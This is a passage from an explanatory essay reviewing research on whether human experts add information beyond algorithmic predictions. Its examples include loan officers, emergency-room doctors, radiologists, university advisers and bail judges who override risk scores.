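Even if a model could learn any skill from examples, a person might still have the advantage of choosing what to find out. A doctor can ask one patient about her sleep and another about his money worries, while a conventional algorithm takes the same inputs for everybody. Iakovlev and Liang (2024) built a mathematical model in *The Value of Context* to work out what this freedom is worth.

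In their model, a person is a list of *n* yes-or-no facts, which together determine something an evaluator wants to estimate, such as how ill the person is. The algorithm gets a large share of the facts, always the same ones. The human gets a smaller share but can learn different facts about different people. Each evaluator's estimate is the average value among everyone who matches the facts that evaluator has.

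Iakovlev and Liang favour the human evaluator in their comparison by assuming that the conversation brings out whichever facts lead to the best result for the person being evaluated. The "value of context" is how much better off that person is than with an evaluator who knows only the standard information in every file. They also assume that nobody knows beforehand which of the other facts matter, or whether a "yes" is good or bad news. Adding facts to the list makes the possible relationships more complicated but doesn't change how much the outcome varies.

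Under these assumptions, the expected value of context approaches zero as the number of possible facts grows. A longer list leaves more facts that the human does not know, whatever she selects, even though it also gives her more possible selections.

A simple example shows which effect is larger. Suppose a list has 10 facts and no standard information, and the human learns one of the facts. Nine remain unknown, so her estimate is an average over 2⁹, or 512, kinds of people. If the true values for these kinds are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, high and low values largely cancel out, and the average is typically only about 0.03 away from her estimate if she had learned nothing. She has 11 options, including learning nothing, and even the best moves the estimate by only about 0.05 on average.

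If the list doubles to 20 facts and she can learn two, she has 211 options, but each leaves an average over 2¹⁸, or 262,144, kinds of people. The best option moves the estimate by less than 0.005 on average. In general, the number of options grows exponentially, but the best of many random draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. The spread between the options shrinks exponentially, which far outweighs the gain from having more of them.

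Iakovlev and Liang find that the algorithm is better than the human for someone who benefits from an accurate evaluation, as a patient usually does, once the list of facts is long enough. If the human learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm 90%, 14 facts are enough, given a mild condition on how the person's benefit varies with the evaluation. Rounding down, the human knows one of the 14 facts and the algorithm knows 12, so the human's estimate averages over 8,192 kinds of people and the algorithm's over four.

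The result reverses for people who prefer not to be measured accurately. A worker who dislikes risk and whose wage equals her evaluation should prefer the human evaluator, who learns less about her and so gives her a more predictable wage.

### When choosing the facts still pays

Iakovlev and Liang make a strong assumption, that nobody knows what matters, and they show that their result can fail without it. If only ten facts about a job applicant matter and an interview can cover all ten, the value of context may remain large no matter how many irrelevant facts there are.

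It may also remain large if the person knows that a particular fact is important. Their example is a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl at the time of the nuclear accident and knows that this raises the risk. In a simple version of this case, the true value lies between −1 and 1, and mentioning the one known fact moves the estimate from 0 to 0.5, even if there are a thousand other facts. The broken leg is another example, since everyone knows that it makes a trip to the cinema unlikely.

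Knowing only the direction in which facts point can be enough for context to remain valuable. In Iakovlev and Liang's example, every "yes" is good news. For someone whose answers are all "yes", revealing 10% of them raises the estimate from 0.25 to 0.275, and this gain does not shrink as the list of answers grows. But the gain is small, and an algorithm with 90% of the same person's answers would reach 0.475. The algorithm can therefore still be the better evaluator even when context remains valuable.

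The theorem and Meehl's evidence do not strengthen each other. Goldberg's formula worked because a high score on a given scale meant the same thing for most patients. Under the theorem's assumptions, nobody would have known whether to add that score or subtract it. There, the effect of each fact depends so heavily on the others that the algorithm does badly too. With 100 independent facts, an algorithm that had 90 of them would still average over 1,024 kinds of people and learn very little. It beats the human only because she learns even less. Most work in banks and hospitals looks more like Goldberg's case, with some facts that usually matter and an occasional surprise.

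The model also leaves out the loan officer's most important advantage, her knowledge of the roadworks. In the model, both evaluators draw on the same list of facts, and the human differs only in how many she can take in and how she picks them. Iakovlev and Liang state that they do not consider information that the human has and the algorithm cannot get, so the theorem does not apply to what the officer knows about the roadworks.

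The theorem does weaken the common argument that people should decide because they can take individual circumstances into account. Conversational language models weaken that argument further, because they can ask each person different questions and handle far more information than a doctor can. To outperform such a model, a person would need to learn something the conversation does not bring out, or know better which questions to ask.

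### Inferring a method from what someone does

A developer might hope to capture that second ability by recording an expert at work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an AI system that first observes a professional's conversations, then drafts work in the professional's manner and learns from each correction. It may do a particular task on its own only after it has needed few corrections and a human has approved the change.

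Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, acknowledge that recovering someone's method from observation is an "underdetermined inverse problem", meaning that many methods would have produced the same behaviour.

Suppose a loan officer decides by looking at ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible kinds of applicant. An archive of 200 decisions covers at most 200 of those kinds. A rule can match every decision in the archive and approve or reject the remaining kinds, of which there are at least 824, in any combination, so at least 2⁸²⁴ rules fit the archive perfectly. Learning software is designed to rank some of these rules above others, usually the simpler or smoother ones. That works well if the officer's own method is of the kind the software ranks highly.

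More decisions would help only if they varied enough. If every baker she approved both kept tidy accounts and answered her questions directly, the bank cannot tell from the archive which of the two she relied on, and ten times as many similar bakers would not help. The bank would need some who kept tidy accounts but dodged her questions. And if she relied on something missing from the archive, such as the state of the street, the software can at best find a recorded fact that tends to accompany it.

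For most purposes the bank does not need her method, because any rule that gives the same answers will do. But rules that match on ordinary applicants may differ on unusual ones, and those are the applicants on whom the bank would most want her opinion.

Weber and Taneja's test gives a faint hint of this. They used published material on one professional approach and had a language model score the system's answers on six qualities, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the system could only look up passages, and 0.957 once it had structured guidance on the professional's method and style. When the requests moved to a new topic, the answers still scored well for the expert's method and voice, but the advice was less useful, with the score for giving a clear, realistic next step falling to 0.770. A different way of generating answers raised that score to 0.905.

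This is weak evidence. Each test used only 40 to 60 prompts, another AI model assigned the scores, and Weber and Taneja report no measure of statistical uncertainty. The results do not establish how much of an expert's skill a language model can learn by observation. The customer-support study is far stronger, but its assistant learned from a great many workers whose successes and failures the company had recorded. Someone trying to copy a single expert will rarely have that much data.

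### Facts outside every record

Better access to data would solve part of the loan officer's problem. The council that dug up the street presumably has a record of the work, and a bank could connect its system to such records or use a language model to search for them. Many facts missing from one organisation's system are recorded in another's, and the main obstacles to finding them are cost and permission.

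Other facts are in no record. Suppose a baker mentions to the officer that her business partner is leaving next month, and nobody has written this down. A model trained on thousands of bakeries might learn that one partnership in 20 breaks up each year, and slightly lower the score of every bakery run by partners. That adjustment would be right for a lender who knows nothing more, but it is much too small for this bakery and slightly too large for the 19 in 20 whose partners stay together. A better model working from the same data could not identify which partnerships will break up.

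Models can thus learn much tacit skill, provided that the skill leaves traces in what people write, say or decide. The partner's departure has left no trace yet, so the system cannot use it until the officer or the baker reports it. A formula may well then weigh it better than the officer would, as the equation weighed the psychiatric staff's impressions better than the staff did. The bank could therefore ask the officer to report what she hears and use the formula to weigh it, though she would need some reason to keep having those conversations.

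## How can unrecorded judgement be tested for its value?

Before a bank pays its loan officer to keep visiting borrowers, it should find out whether her impressions predict anything that its records do not. Comparing the accuracy of her forecasts with the formula's will not show this, because she may forecast worse than the formula and still know something it leaves out. That comparison is sensible if the bank has to choose one of them.

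### Worse forecasts from better information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate this with a simple model. The outcome is

Y = X + U + noise,

where X is what the records contain and U is something only the expert can observe. An algorithm that has X does best to predict X. The expert sees both X and U but uses them crudely. She notices only whether each is good or bad news, counts +1 for good and −1 for bad, and adds the two together, perhaps with some random variation of her own.

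Suppose X is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, U is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and there is no noise. The algorithm misses U, so it is always off by exactly 1 and its average squared error is 1. The expert gets U right but treats an X of 3 as 1 and an X of −3 as −1, so she is off by 2 half the time and her average squared error is 2. The algorithm is more accurate, but someone with the records and both forecasts could work out U from the expert's forecast, add it to the algorithm's, and be right every time.

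Suppose a second expert predicts +1 or −1 from X alone. Her average squared error is 3, and her forecast adds no information to the records. Both experts predict less accurately than the algorithm, but the bank could drop only the second without losing information. The clinicians who did worse than formulas in Meehl's comparisons may have been like either expert.

The bank therefore needs to know whether the expert's forecast says anything about the outcome once the records are taken into account. Alur and colleagues start from the hypothesis that it does not. In symbols, this null hypothesis is

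Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

where Ŷ is the expert's prediction. It means that among cases with the same records, the expert's decision is no help in predicting the outcome. If the data contradict this, no algorithm restricted to those records can fully replace her, however sophisticated it is, because an algorithm has to treat identical records identically.

### Swapping decisions between identical cases

Alur and colleagues call their test of this hypothesis ExpertTest. The analyst pairs cases whose records are identical, or as close as possible. For each pair, she tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions, leaving the records and outcomes unchanged. She then counts the mistakes in the altered data, or uses another measure of loss. She repeats this perhaps a thousand times and sees how often the randomly swapped decisions do as well as the expert's actual ones. If the expert knew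 nothing beyond the records, the expert's decisions within a pair were interchangeable, and swapping them should help as often as it hurts.

Suppose four patients come to an emergency room. Anna and Ben have identical records, and so do Carla and Dev. The doctor admits Anna and Carla, who turn out to need urgent treatment, and sends home Ben and Dev, who turn out to be fine. There are four equally likely results of the coin tosses:

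| Decisions swapped | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Anna and Ben | 2 |
| Carla and Dev | 2 |
| Both pairs | 4 |

Random swapping equals the doctor's record one time in four and never beats it. ExpertTest breaks ties with a coin toss, so the p-value, roughly the probability of doing this well by chance, is about one in eight. Four patients are too few to conclude much from, but with ten pairs like these, swapping would equal the doctor's record only one time in 1,024.

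A pair provides evidence only if the doctor treated the two patients differently and their outcomes differed. If she admitted both Anna and Ben, swapping her decisions would change nothing. A doctor who admits nearly everyone therefore leaves few useful pairs, however much she knows.

The test also works less well when the paired patients' records differ. If Anna's blood pressure is slightly lower than Ben's, the doctor may have admitted her because of that recorded difference. Alur and colleagues show that the resulting error stays small if experts tend to treat patients with similar records similarly, but close matches are hard to find when records are long.

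### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018 with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency-room doctors have to decide whether to admit such patients. They can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

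The researchers treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, which they defined as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a given score. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a bad outcome who were admitted, and specificity is the share of the others who were sent home.

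| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Score above 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Score above 2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Score above 7 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The doctors are far less accurate than the rule that admits patients who score above 7. But that rule would have sent home about 400 of the roughly 1,500 patients who had a bad outcome, whereas the doctors sent home about 15. Accuracy gives the same weight to an unnecessary night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage, which no doctor would accept. The rule that admits patients who score above 1 is a fairer comparison, since it is nearly as sensitive as the doctors and still somewhat more accurate.

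The researchers compared 500 pairs of patients who matched on all nine characteristics. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 21 pairs, better in 2, and no different in 477. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine characteristics, each of the 23 pairs where swapping mattered would have been equally likely to go either way, and 21 or more would have favoured the doctors' actual decisions only about once in 30,000 times. The published p-value is "below 0.001" because the researchers used 1,000 sets of random swaps, which cannot produce a much smaller number.

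The doctors do better however much worse it is to miss a haemorrhage than to waste a bed, because each swap that changes the number of errors either adds or removes one of each kind.

The doctors thus seem to have used something outside the nine characteristics. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score ignores. A doctor can learn this by asking, but for many patients it is already in the electronic record, where the doctor may have read it, and a hospital could add it to the score. A system with richer data might therefore capture everything these doctors knew. To find out, the hospital would have to repeat the test with the richer record as X, which would leave far fewer identical patients to compare.

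The test shows that the doctors had useful information, but not how much it was worth. A hospital deciding whether to automate also needs to know its worth, and for which patients a doctor's opinion makes a difference.

### Finding the cases where a person helps

A year later, in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) proposed a way to find those patients without requiring identical records. They look for groups of cases that are "algorithmically indistinguishable", meaning no algorithm of a chosen kind can tell who in the group is more likely to have the outcome.

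The exact definition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The analyst chooses a class of algorithms, such as all decision trees of a certain size. A group of patients is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm in the class, the covariance between the algorithm's predictions and the outcomes within the group is within a small number α of zero. The group can include an old patient with normal blood pressure and a young one with low blood pressure, as long as no algorithm in the class can usefully rank them.

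If the class contains only a few algorithms, the analyst can group cases so that each algorithm gives similar predictions for all the cases in a group. For a larger class, she can start with a rough predictor and keep improving it until no algorithm in the class does much better than the predictor among cases the predictor scores alike. Each set of cases with similar scores then forms a group. Within each group, she checks whether the expert's predictions still correlate with the outcomes, and if they do, she uses them to adjust the forecast.

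Alur and colleagues prove that this adjustment pays. Within any group,

error with the expert + 4 × covariance² ≤ error of any algorithm in the class + 2α,

where the errors are average squared errors and the covariance is between the expert's predictions and the outcomes.

Suppose half the patients in a group are ill, and a doctor calls half of them ill and is right 70% of the time. No algorithm in the class can do better than predict a 50% chance of illness for everyone, which has a squared error of 0.25. Using the doctor's opinion, the hospital can predict 70% for those she calls ill and 30% for the rest, which lowers the error to 0.21. The covariance between her opinion and the outcome is 0.1, so by the formula the improvement should be 4 × 0.1², or 0.04, which matches the drop in error. If her opinion had no covariance with the outcome, it would not change the predictions.

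The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms and three radiologists to look for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 patients, nearly 30% of the total, as ill, and the radiologists could make distinctions within this group. The first radiologist correctly recognised 42.9% of the healthy patients in it.

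The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients were ill and 42 were healthy. A hospital that simply followed the first radiologist's opinion would have avoided false alarms for 18 of the healthy patients but missed 17 of the ill ones. The opinion is still informative. A patient's chance of illness is 72% before the radiologist gives an opinion, 79% if the radiologist says the patient is ill, and 49% if not. The hospital might sensibly order another scan for the patients the radiologist would clear.

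This result concerns a different kind of knowledge from the emergency-room result. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information about the patients. If they saw something that the eight algorithms missed, it was in the picture, and another algorithm might find it. The experiment also treated the majority opinion of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the apparent skill may be reading X-rays the way radiologists usually do, whether or not that is right.

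The researchers addressed the first worry in a second experiment, where people guessed from photographs which groups had solved an "escape room" puzzle. The algorithms worked from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. This time the class contained every decision tree up to five levels deep, which is infinitely many. The resulting predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of human subjects. But the human guesses were informative within every subset of photographs that the trees could not tell apart. People seem to have noticed something in the photographs that the 33 features left out, or at least that shallow trees could not extract from those features.

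*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to the bleeding patients. The 2,893 cases used to build the groups contained 669 different combinations of the nine characteristics. Most combinations were shared by only a handful of patients, too few to tell whether a doctor helps in those cases. Grouping patients whom small decision trees could not distinguish reduced the 669 combinations to 7 groups.

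The doctors' decisions were still informative within some of these groups, but including them improved the forecasts only slightly. On 724 patients the researchers had set aside for checking, the average squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362 with the doctors' decisions included, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that the doctors knew something is very strong, but what they knew may add little to the average forecast.

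The doctors' judgement may add more if the hospital consults them selectively. The researchers considered every policy that, for each of the seven groups, admits everyone, discharges everyone or leaves the decision to the doctor. One policy consults doctors about a single group and automates 86% of decisions. It would have admitted 97.4% of patients with a bad outcome and 53.6% of the others, whereas the doctors admitted 77.0% of the others. The researchers warn that this is probably not safe enough because, under the guidelines, automatic rules should catch at least 99% of patients at risk. A more cautious policy automatically admits the highest-risk group, which is 7.6% of patients, and leaves all other decisions to doctors. Its results are identical to the doctors' because they admitted everyone in that group.

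### When the decision changes the outcome

A radiologist's opinion does not affect whether a lung has already collapsed, but many professionals are supposed to change what happens. If a university adviser tells a struggling student to drop a course and the student then passes the others, the adviser may have foreseen the result or caused it.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied such advisers at Georgia State University. The university had taken part in a randomised trial of intensive advising, in which software flagged students at risk and specially trained advisers met them regularly. It assigned 520 students to the programme and 517 to ordinary advising. After four years, students in the programme had earned about six more credits on average, and after six years their graduation rate was 7% higher. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven participating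 institutions to find significant benefits.

The trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it does not show whether the software or the advisers produced the results. But the advisers kept unusually good records. They logged 5,269 meetings, marked which of 20 types of intervention they had used in each, and wrote 1,888 free-text comments.

Schechtman and colleagues count an intervention as expert only if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of a fact the algorithm did not have, and that fact makes it work better. One adviser, for example, learned that a student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, and arranged a timetable with classrooms close together. Giving the same timetable to everyone would not count, even if it did no harm.

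The researchers adapted ExpertTest by swapping interventions between students with similar records. After they removed incomplete records, they had 424 students to work with. Five types of intervention passed:

| Intervention | What it went with |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | Higher grades that term |
| Telling the student to make an appointment | Lower grades that term |
| Correcting the student's schedule | Lower grades that term |
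| Discussing problems with progress | Lower grades that term |
| Recommending a schedule | Staying enrolled the next term |

These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data, or 67%. Schechtman and colleagues therefore estimate that two in three interventions were plausibly targeted using context from outside the algorithm.

The estimate is tentative because it counts every intervention of a type that passed, including routine ones such as the schedules advisers recommended to most students by default. All five results were barely significant after correction for the number of tests, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.05. No intervention in a student's first year passed a test against outcomes after four years.

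A more serious problem is that the researchers counted only part of the university's data as the algorithm's information. They matched students only on the current term and on what the university knew at enrolment, such as school grades and entrance test scores, because the test could not easily handle data that change over time. An adviser who noticed that a student had failed two courses last term, and so discussed problems with progress, could pass this test using only information already in the university's database. The researchers did not have the actual risk scores either. The test may show that advisers had more information than the university had at enrolment, which is a much weaker claim than that they had more than its software had.

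Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of students' characteristics, advisers' actions and outcomes, however good, can never establish expert targeting by themselves. They construct two causal explanations, one with expert targeting and one without, that produce exactly the same data.

In a simplified example, advisers recommend a schedule to 50 of 100 students with identical records, and 45 of those 50 enrol again next term. Of the other 50, 35 enrol again. Perhaps the advisers picked out students at risk of leaving because of timetable clashes, and only 35 of them would have stayed without help. Or perhaps students who already intended to stay asked for a schedule, and 45 would have stayed anyway. The advice kept ten more students enrolled in the first case and none in the second, but the university's records are the same in both.

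The negative results are also ambiguous. When an intervention is associated with lower grades, the advisers may have harmed the students or may have recognised which ones were in trouble. To find out which was more likely, Schechtman and colleagues read and classified 1,594 of the advisers' comments. They then looked more closely at meetings with one of the five interventions and noted each reason the adviser gave for it. For comparison, they did the same for three interventions that had not passed the test.

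The comments mostly support the kinder explanation. Advisers corrected schedules because a student had taken on too much or was having trouble with a particular course. One let a student drop mathematics until the summer, when the student could give it more attention. Another talked a student out of a "break" from mathematics because it would have delayed the degree. The reasons for interventions that had passed were also more varied. For financial interventions, which had not passed, advisers nearly always gave the same reason, that money was holding up a student's registration.

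But the comments also contain some requests from students, as in the second explanation of the schedule example. The most common reason for telling a student to make an appointment, accounting for 109 of the 166 recorded, was low engagement, such as missing an earlier appointment. A calendar could record a missed appointment, so noticing one takes little perception. The comments are good evidence that advisers had reasons beyond the enrolment data, but not that acting on those reasons helped. They also include only what advisers chose to write down.

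### Outcomes that nobody sees

Decisions can also determine which outcomes anyone observes. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would miss his trial only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it complicates studies of judges who override bail recommendations.

Suppose 100 bakers with identical records apply for loans. The loan officer turns down 30 because they dodged her questions, and lends to the other 70, of whom 7 default. A formula that learns from these loans will predict a 10% default rate for anyone with that record, including the 30 she rejected, and an auditor who trusts the formula will conclude that she turned away good customers. The auditor may be right, but the bank has no record of whether those 30 would have repaid. If 18 of them would have defaulted, she was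 right to refuse them.

The emergency-room study largely avoids this problem, because the researchers could see whether patients who went home later came back. They also point out that a different specialist usually decided whether an admitted patient needed an urgent procedure, so the emergency-room doctor was not judging her own decision. Some of the problem remains, because a patient in hospital may have a procedure for bleeding that would have stopped by itself, and the study counts this as a bad outcome. If the same patient had gone home and recovered, or later gone to a hospital outside the system, the study would have recorded none.

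This could make a doctor look perceptive when she is not. If she chose between identical patients by tossing a coin, 40% of those she admitted might have an urgent procedure, while only 6% of those she sent home died or returned. In pairs where exactly one patient had a bad outcome, it would then be the admitted patient about ten times as often as the one sent home, close to the study's ratio of 21 to 2. For this to explain the whole result, about 34 of every 40 patients who were sent home but would have had a procedure in hospital would have to come to no recorded harm. That proportion seems high, but a lower one would still make the evidence look stronger than it is.

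Random assignment helps with both problems. Suppose the bank randomly assigns applications from bakers with this record to either the officer or a more lenient colleague. Each then gets about the same mix of honest and evasive applicants, even though no record shows who is which. Out of every 100, the officer approves 70 and sees 7 defaults, while her colleague approves 90 and sees 17. If he approves everyone she would have approved and 20 more, those 20 account for the 10 extra defaults. The formula put their risk of default at 10%, but half defaulted, so she had noticed something real that was not in their records.

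Without random assignment, the comparison would prove little, because the lenient officer might work in a poorer district. Schechtman and colleagues similarly suggest assigning advisers to students at random, to separate the effect of advisers' discretion from that of the software.

Even then, the method assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one approves, which is false if the two are suspicious of different people. It also needs a great many cases, and it provides no information about the 10 applicants whom both officers would refuse. To learn about them, the bank would have to lend to a few at random and accept some losses. A hospital can't do the equivalent, because it would have to send home patients whom every doctor wanted to admit.

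## When people can override a system, do they use what they know?

A test like ExpertTest can show that a loan officer knows something that is not in the bank's records, but this does not mean the bank should let her overrule its scoring system. She may also overrule it when she has nothing to add, or misjudge how much a real fact matters. The bank needs to know the net effect of all her overrides, which researchers have tried to measure in several workplaces where people have the final say.

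### Bail judges against an algorithm

A bail judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who see an algorithm's recommendation and may overrule it for any reason. Under the law there, judges are supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. Bail is easier to study than most decisions because judges have a single legitimate goal and courts record whether released defendants misbehave.

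In the 2023 working paper, which has the same main results, Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommends detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges departed from its advice in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

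A judge who releases only the safest few defendants will see little misconduct, however poor her judgement is. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm does would release the same people, so any gap between their misconduct rates comes from her disagreements with its ranking.

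But she kept some of those 80 low-scoring defendants in jail, and nobody can observe what they would have done outside, which is the selective labels problem again. The researchers dealt with it by using the court's rota, which assigns cases to judges more or less at random within a given shift and period. Each judge therefore gets a similar mix of low-scoring defendants, but some release more of them than others. Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see 11% misbehave, and judges who release 90% see 12%. Extending the line to 100% gives 13%, an estimate of the rate if the algorithm released the whole group. The judge whose rate was 16% is then three percentage points worse than the algorithm.

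The loan officer comparison assumed that the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one does. That would be a bad assumption here, because judges with the same release rate had very different results. This method instead assumes that the trend across judges continues up to a 100% release rate. The trend hardly needs extending for the groups with the lowest scores, because at least one judge usually released everyone in them. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour of the remaining defendants, their main result barely changed.

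Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' disagreements with the algorithm raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 points, or about 15%.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, but this estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. About 15.9% of released defendants misbehaved, and an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of those in jail would have misbehaved, so the judges were on the whole jailing the safer defendants. But if the true figure for all defendants were 16%, which is within the margin of error, those in jail would have been slightly riskier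 than those released.

The judges may have had aims other than a low misconduct rate, but these are unlikely to explain the result. They might care more about violence than about missed court dates, for instance. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, and at more and less serious charges. In every such group, at least 74% of judges did worse. These checks cannot rule out every private aim a judge might have.

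### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. To study what made the difference, the researchers separated the judges who had very probably done worse than the algorithm from everyone else. The better group brought misconduct 1.5 points below the algorithm's level, and the other group raised it by 3.5 points. Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so the differences were not just luck.

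The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar risk scores. They also treated the recorded facts alike. For example, both groups were about 13 to 15 points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the risk score alone would suggest.

The researchers then trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts the algorithm had. The two models performed about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. A weaker judge would therefore do better if she weighed the recorded facts as she usually does and ignored everything else she noticed.

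Luck may explain some of this. The researchers sorted the judges by how their decisions turned out, and an imitation of a lucky judge copies her habits but not her luck, so she would seem to beat it even if she knew nothing extra. Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because performance persisted from one half of the cases to the other. Angelova and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive.

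The researchers could see much of what the judges knew and the algorithm did not. The judges generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted under five minutes. They worked from a printed report, and the researchers could read most of what was in it. The report contained the risk scores and details that the algorithm ignored, such as a full description of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone number, and any warning from a court officer.

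The weaker judges used some of these details badly. They were much less likely than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whose report listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although this did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better judges attached more to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

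The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. Judges sometimes hear the case of someone arrested for a killing or another very violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' rate did not change significantly.

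It is harder to say how the better judges used the report. When the researchers added its extra details to the imitation model, the model still reproduced almost none of the 1.5-point advantage. These judges may have combined the details in ways the model missed, or noticed something in the wording of a charge or during the brief hearing. An auditor with the same report could not have reconstructed how they reached their decisions.

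### Where the system has little to go on

A bail algorithm has a lot of information about a defendant with a long criminal record, and other systems also have much more information about some cases than others. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides raised profit on growing products and lowered it on mature ones, probably because a growing product has little sales history for a tool to learn from. A merchant who talks to customers may therefore know things the data don't yet show. With a product that has sold steadily for years, she is more likely to be overriding a good forecast.

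A similar pattern appeared in an experiment on trade credit, where suppliers decide how long business customers can wait to pay. Costello, Down and Mehta gave half the lenders on a platform more freedom to depart from an automated recommendation. Those lenders reduced their credit risk more than the others did, especially with privately owned customers that had no social media accounts. An automated system would probably find little public information about such firms.

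Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe this experiment in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, alongside their own study of a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020, automated its decisions completely from 2021, and began using loan officers again in mid-2023. By then a new cap on interest rates prevented it from charging risky borrowers enough to cover their defaults, and competition was pushing it towards customers about whom soft information seemed to matter more. The officers it brought in were new hires with experience at other lenders.

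The company's AI system analyses over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. The company then assigns the application to a random officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and must write down the reasons. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with the profit they calculated the company would have made on the AI's terms. The officers' changes raised profit on average, mostly because they altered the size of the loan.

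The effect varied widely from loan to loan, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount lent, or 18,000 yuan on a loan of 300,000 yuan. The table gives the researchers' estimates in yuan for a loan of this size.

| What the officer brought | How the researchers detected it | Difference in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Long comments, or comments on matters such as family support or the reason for a lawsuit | 600 to 1,400 yuan more |
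| Conflicting interests or weak supervision | The officer and borrower came from the same town, the employee who handled the application worked in a remote area, or the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | 1,700 to 2,900 yuan less |
| Distrust of the AI, or tiredness | The officer asked for data the AI had already processed, the borrower's finances were complex, or the decision fell at a peak hour or near a holiday | 700 to 4,300 yuan less |

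The benefit of soft information is therefore smaller than most of the losses in the other rows. An officer may know something useful about a borrower, but being tired or wanting to help someone from her home town could easily cancel the benefit of that knowledge.

In July 2024 the company began evaluating officers on the quality of the loans they approved as well as the number. After that, soft information added more to profit and conflicts of interest did less damage, but distrust of the AI and tiredness did more damage. Officers may have become more reluctant to rely on the AI because bad loans now hurt their evaluations more, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

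The study has two weaknesses. It covers only loans that officers approved, so it leaves out borrowers whom the AI recommended but an officer refused, and those refusals may have been the officers' best or worst decisions. The profit on the AI's terms is also hypothetical, because nobody knows how the same borrower would have behaved with a larger loan or a higher rate. Chen, Cheng and their co-authors calculated this profit in several ways and reached similar conclusions about what raised and lowered the officers' contribution.

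### When the system itself is faulty

People may also catch mistakes the system makes with data it was supposed to have. In August 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave the staff of its child-welfare hotline a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The tool uses the county's administrative records to predict how likely the children are to have further contact with the welfare system or to be removed from home. The call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending someone to investigate. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool displays a "mandatory" label, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

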